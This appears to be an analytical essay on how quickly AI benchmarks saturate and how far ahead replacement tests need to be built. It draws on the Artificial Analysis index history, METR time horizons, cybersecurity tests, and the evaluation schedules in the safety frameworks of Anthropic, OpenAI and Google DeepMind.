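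Limited staff time can create a gap even when the tasks exist. METR warns that it may measure a model long after release, or skip it entirely, because its capacity is limited.

Developers also have to check the tasks they write, because many turn out to be unusable. OpenAI kept fewer than a third of the problems it reviewed for SWE-bench Verified, so a developer who wants 500 good tasks may need well over 1,500 candidates.

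Evaluations still need checking and repair after launch. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, added a test of reasoning over long documents in August 2025 and was still correcting errors in the answer key 13 months later. Its grading software for SciCode, a scientific programming test, failed some correct but slow programs because it gave them only 60 seconds to run. The company later raised the limit to 300 seconds. A lead-time estimate that leaves out time for such repairs would be too short.

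Eight months therefore looks reasonable for a substantial new test, but it may be too short for one that needs long human baselines. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. If so, better planning can remove only part of the delay.

### The upgrade record at Artificial Analysis

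The version history of the Intelligence Index shows how often one organisation has had to replace its tests. The five full versions date from January 2024, February 2025, September 2025, January 2026 and October 2026, so the intervals were 13, 7, 4 and 9 months. The smaller updates between them have become much more frequent.

| Date | Version | Tests dropped or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.1 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
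| January 2026 | 4.0 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| June 2026 | 4.1 | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom |
| September 2026 | 4.2 | GPQA Diamond |
| September 2026 | 4.3 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, AA-LCR, GDPval-AA, the first CritPt |

Version 4.0 of the index had ten tests. Nine months later, only AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, was still included, in revised form. Some of the others had been replaced with harder related tests, such as a 40-problem hard subset of a new version of the physics test CritPt.

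The nine tests with both a joining and a leaving month on record stayed in the index for a median of nine months. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking, a test of customer-service conversations, each lasted three months, and AA-LCR, the long-document test, lasted fourteen. The median is still nine months when tests still in use are included as unfinished stays. These stays are shorter than the two-year lifespans estimated earlier, partly because the index often adopts a test some time after its release and may drop it for reasons other than saturation. But if a test stays for nine months and its successor takes eight to build, the developer has about a month after the test's adoption to start work on the successor.

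The company has also been slow to drop tests at times. The best score on GPQA Diamond passed 90% in November 2025, but *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* lists it among the seven tests that version 4.0 kept in January. The test stayed in the index until September. When announcing that change, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable through several major model launches. Frontier models then improved so quickly that the company released parts of version 5 early, after months of preparation.

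That was possible because parts of the next version were ready. One was GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks based on long professional documents. The best score on it was initially 33.2%. At the typical pace, that score would reach 44% in about two and a half months, so a developer with an eight-month lead time should have started on its replacement by mid-November.

### Building tests that need replacing less often

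**Staggered difficulty.** A developer can build the next level of difficulty at the same time as the current one. The next level should be harder by at least as much as models improve in one lead time. If models gain 15 index points a year and the lead time is eight months, that is 10 points. Lee estimates that adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would extend the life of METR's suite by at least a couple of years. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours to 160 hours takes 3.7 doublings, or about 26 months if time horizons double every seven months. At METR's more recent estimate of 131 days per doubling, it takes about 16 months.

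*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests using unsolved problems for the hardest level. These need no answer key and can't leak, but somebody has to check each proposed solution, and nobody knows in advance how hard the problems are.

**Shared tasks and shared models.** A new test can continue an old series if the two versions share some tasks or if the same models take both. METR's January expansion used both methods. Of the 228 tasks, 102 were unchanged from the original suite, and METR re-tested 14 of its 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

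Scores from models that take both tests can also be used to estimate how much longer the new one will last. Suppose the best model scores 60% on the old test and 20% on the new one, and both have the typical slope of 4. In logits, those scores are 0.41 and −1.39, so the new test is 1.79 logits harder. Scores on such a test rise by about 2.2 logits a year, so the new one should saturate about ten months after the old one. That is barely enough time if a replacement takes eight months to build.

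Anthropic uses this kind of scale for its own tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method combines internal and public benchmarks and shows which of them are now too easy for a model.

Regular updates to LiveBench and LiveCodeBench guard against memorised answers but don't by themselves make the questions harder. Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench in January 2026 and no longer reports it. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has new problems every year. Artificial Analysis replaced the 2024 set with the 2025 set in August 2025, then dropped the new set five months later. If models improve by 15 index points a year, a refreshed benchmark would have to get about 1.25 points harder every month to keep up, and its organisers would have to measure that increase.

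Some tests compare models by having judges choose between two models' answers, then turn those choices into Elo ratings, which have no fixed maximum. For AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, the company sets one configuration of GPT-5.5 at 1,000 and converts ratings into index scores with (Elo − 500) / 2,000, so an Elo rating of 2,500 gives the maximum index score. The company may change these settings as models improve. The tasks can still go stale, because judges have trouble choosing between two excellent answers to an easy request.

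When Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, it said the test no longer separated frontier models well enough, but it gave no numerical threshold. It kept running the test and publishing results, which is sensible because the scores can still show that a model has got worse. A better retirement rule would be written before anyone knows which models it will favour. It would set the score that starts work on a successor, the evidence needed to retire the old test, and how long both will run together. Reward models need a different trigger, based on how far the policy has moved.

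### Cybersecurity tests in 2026

Tests of hacking ability became too easy before replacements were ready. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models like Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 now easily solve older tests, which set narrow puzzles such as scripted hacking challenges. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests useless. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the rise in Cybench scores during 2025 also supports it.

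The deadline for US federal agencies to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models was 1 August 2026, more than half a year after Slater's team had given up on the public tests. Laboratories and governments may have had better private tests, but outsiders couldn't check.

The trigger table would have given an earlier warning. The US AI Safety Institute had measured a score of 45% on Cybench by the start of 2025, just past the trigger for an eight-month lead time. A replacement begun then would have been ready around September 2025, shortly before Slater's team wrote off the existing tests. This is one benchmark viewed in hindsight, and its scores happened to rise at close to the pace the table assumes.

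Constantin also quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warns that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

### What safety frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger protections. These frameworks give more guidance on when to test a model again than on when to replace a test.

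Anthropic originally evaluated its models every three months. It once finished a round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that under the three-month schedule, teams had to run frequent evaluations when they could have been improving their methods. A schedule that is too tight can therefore delay the next test. The current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. For internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it allows 30 days.

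On a typical benchmark, a score of 50% would rise to 75% in the six months between two reports, or to 90% if growth had doubled.

Anthropic has also given up several fixed rules. Its first policy called for a safety buffer, so that a model scaled up sixfold would still be short of a dangerous ability. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because its techniques couldn't support such predictions with confidence. It stopped specifying tests in advance because its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one, which was the closest thing in the policy to a lead-time rule. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. That is fair, but it could have kept the principle of building the next test early without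 tying it to levels.

**OpenAI** schedules tests around releases, not at fixed intervals. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests with preset thresholds before deployment. If a model stays below the thresholds, an internal safety group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. If a model reaches a threshold, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or laboratory studies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach.

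As the previous section explained, such tests can clear a model only while some models still fail them. Once every model passes, each release needs evidence that takes longer to gather. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model could do with better tools. It also begins work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has. It would make sense to start work on replacement tests at the same point. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold for biology, OpenAI announced plans to expand testing as well as safeguards.

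**Google DeepMind** comes closest to the timing rule. It builds its risk assessments on early-warning evaluations (Google DeepMind, 2025). It aims to set each test's alert threshold low enough to flag a dangerous ability that models might reach before the next round of testing. If progress speeds up, the company can lower the threshold or test more often. On a typical benchmark with six months between rounds, an alert at 25% would come one round before models reached 50%. If growth doubled, the alert would have to be at 10% to give the same warning.

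An alert threshold protects developers against being surprised by a model, but the test must still be able to measure further progress. A developer needs one score that triggers safeguards and a lower or earlier one that triggers work on the next test.

### Objections to replacing tests early

Replacing a test can break a long trend. METR's January expansion of its task set shortened its estimated doubling time, and *METR Time Horizons* treats the faster estimate as the most relevant news in the update. Changing the tasks can therefore change how people see AI progress. The obvious solution is to run the old and new tests side by side and keep publishing both series, as METR does on its website.

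Models have to be run on both tests promptly. METR couldn't re-test some older models because companies had withdrawn them, and others would have needed major changes to the software around them. Only part of the period in which both tests work is therefore useful, which lowers h and is a reason to finish the replacement earlier. Even with this overlap, linking the two tests doesn't answer Lewis's earlier objection that capability scales lack equal units.

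Harder tests may also measure something different. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy and need little specialist knowledge, while its long ones often involve machine-learning code. A rising time horizon therefore reflects both endurance and expertise. Lee also worries that real work is rarely as self-contained and easy to check as test tasks, and that this difference matters more as tasks get longer.

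Developers can partly address this by including both short and long tasks that need the same knowledge in a test. They can also check whether the new test ranks models roughly as the old one did before it saturated. A large disagreement should delay the switch, but agreement doesn't prove the new test is sound, since both tests could share a flaw. Artificial Analysis has moved towards messier office work, which probably makes its tests more relevant, but several of them now depend on judge models, which the company has also had to replace. In August 2026 it changed the graders for several tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that scores rose slightly and rankings stayed largely the same.

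The last objection is that developers may pick new tests on which their own models score well, since high scores sell products. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, AI companies had long used the three benchmarks removed in version 4.0 of the index in their marketing. Outside testers can drop such benchmarks more freely. Since September 2026, Artificial Analysis has also given at least 40% of its index to tests with private questions or answers.

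Even an independent tester decides which tests to add and when, and either choice can change which company leads. It would help if the tester published the rule for retiring old tests and the general design of the new tasks before testing the next models. It would also help to report old and new results together for at least one round of releases, so that readers could easily see whether a company's ranking depended on the switch.
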